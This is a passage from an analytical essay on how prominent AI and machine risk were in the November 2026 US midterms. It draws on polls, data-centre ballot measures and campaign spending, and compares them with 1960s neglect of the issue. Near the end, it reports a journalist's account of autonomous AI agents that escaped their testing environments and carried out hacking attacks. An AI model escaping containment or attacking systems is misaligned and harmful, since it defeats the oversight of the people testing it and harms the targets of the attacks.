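The public agenda was no less crowded by the US elections of November 2026. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported for Gallup that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran led voters' priorities. AI nevertheless became a campaign issue. Lawyers at WilmerHale, in the client alert *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), called it newly prominent and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda.

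How prominent machine risk appears in polls depends on the question asked. In a 2026 poll listed in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 26 percent of Americans named the government as the country's most important problem, 17 percent named inflation and 9 percent named immigration. Only 1 percent, or about ten people in a sample of about 1,000, named the advancement of computers and technology, a category wider than AI.

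Other polls gave similar results. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Was this the AI election?* that fewer than 0.5 percent of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, which put the issue in joint nineteenth place. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent picked AI as the country's most important problem, a larger share than picked education.

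Pollsters who asked about AI directly got very different answers from those who let people name issues unprompted. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, cited an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. A voter can call many issues major, and this question combined AI with data centres. The Harris polls on pollution in the 1970s had a similar gap between prompted and unprompted answers.

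A low rank in an open-ended poll question is also weak evidence of neglect. The environment, too, got 1 percent in the same Gallup poll, yet it has had a federal agency, major laws and many professional researchers for half a century. Machine risk had none of these in 1970, which is stronger evidence of its neglect than any poll result.

### Jobs, electricity bills and control

Most of the concern about AI in 2026 was about subjects other than machine risk. WilmerHale reported that candidates of both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Hashim and colleagues also thought AI mattered to voters mainly because it fed wider worries about corruption, jobs and the cost of electricity.

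Pollsters have measured fear of job loss separately. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before. The 1964 debate about automation also turned a question about machines into one about work.

Opposition to data centres was broader. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72 percent of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community. Local voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centres that November, and according to Gage, 40 went against the industry. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026), citing Semafor, reports that Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

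These votes could slow AI development even though few voters cast them for that reason. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45 percent of planned US data centre capacity. This would be absorption with a useful side effect for anyone worried about machine risk. But companies might build elsewhere, and banning a data centre to keep electricity cheap does not address what goals the machines inside should have.

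Fear of losing control is much harder to find in the polls. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the nearest figure, which is that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Some of them surely feared that such systems would escape control, but others may have been thinking of their jobs or may have distrusted the companies, and the figure does not separate these reasons. Among the campaign advertisements, Hashim and colleagues treat as a striking exception one in Montana in which Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warned that AI might cause human extinction.

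The evidence does not show that worries about jobs and electricity bills displaced the fear of losing control of AI. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent trade-off between people's concern about near and remote risks of AI, and candidates who raised one danger may have made voters more willing to hear about another. The 2026 polls cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how many people would have named machine risk if electricity had been cheap.

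Observers also disagreed about how much AI affected the election. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thought AI had decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. His reading better reflects what remains uncertain. Two campaign groups critical of the AI industry opposed eleven candidates, all of whom lost, but because the election was a landslide, this is weak evidence that the groups' money changed the result.

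Congress may nevertheless take up machine risk directly. Hashim expected a law with mandatory testing and official approval of the most powerful models, though the president would still have to sign it. WilmerHale expected members to ask companies how they test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, but the law firm advises companies on such inquiries and so has some interest in predicting them. If this happens, legislators will be acting on a danger that only a tiny share of voters rank first, as Congress nearly did with recombinant DNA in 1977.

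Members of Congress now have people pressing them to pay attention to machine risk. By Gage's count, political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, $44.4 million of it from groups that favour stronger safeguards. Machine risk now has what Hilgartner and Bosk call operatives, people who work to promote a public problem. In 1964, a member of Congress who wanted to hold a hearing on it would have struggled to find any witness besides Wiener.

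### Why capable systems confound the comparison

AI risk later gained attention despite wars and inflation, so competition from other issues is not enough to keep it off the agenda. Such competition may still have contributed to the neglect of machine risk in 1960. Machines had changed completely by the later period, and a strong claim can gain attention despite competing issues that would have kept a weaker one off the agenda.

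Zhu's model of competing issues illustrates the difficulty of comparing periods. Machine risk settled at about 0.06 percent of public concern when it received two stories a year and competing issues received 60 a week. If capable systems brought it 20 stories a week, its share would rise to 14 percent, more than 200 times as much, even if coverage of those issues doubled to 120 stories a week. Someone who compared only the two dates would wrongly conclude that competition didn't matter.

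Capable systems also changed most of the other conditions at once. Wiener had to ask readers to imagine a machine that did something its makers did not want, but by 2026 reporters could describe incidents. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes the journalist Toluse Olorunnipa on swarms of autonomous AI agents that had escaped their testing environments that summer and carried out hacking attacks. Researchers could now run experiments on real systems, and legislators could require tests before release because there were systems to test. Machine risk had acquired every item it lacked in the table above because of these systems.

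This somewhat favours the weak-claim explanation, since attention came when the evidence improved, while the competing concerns were still present. But someone who favours the crowding-out explanation can accept this and still argue that fewer competing concerns in 1960 would have meant a few more researchers, who might have strengthened the claim sooner.

Comparing weeks instead of decades would avoid much of the problem, because AI systems change little in two weeks, while a war can fill the news overnight. Researchers could count stories about losing control of AI in the two weeks before the Iran war began and the two weeks after, and do the same for other sudden events since 2022, leaving out any that involved AI. They would need to count stories about jobs and data centres separately. If stories about losing control fell most, that would be the first direct evidence that machine risk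 is easier to displace than the nearer problems people group with it.
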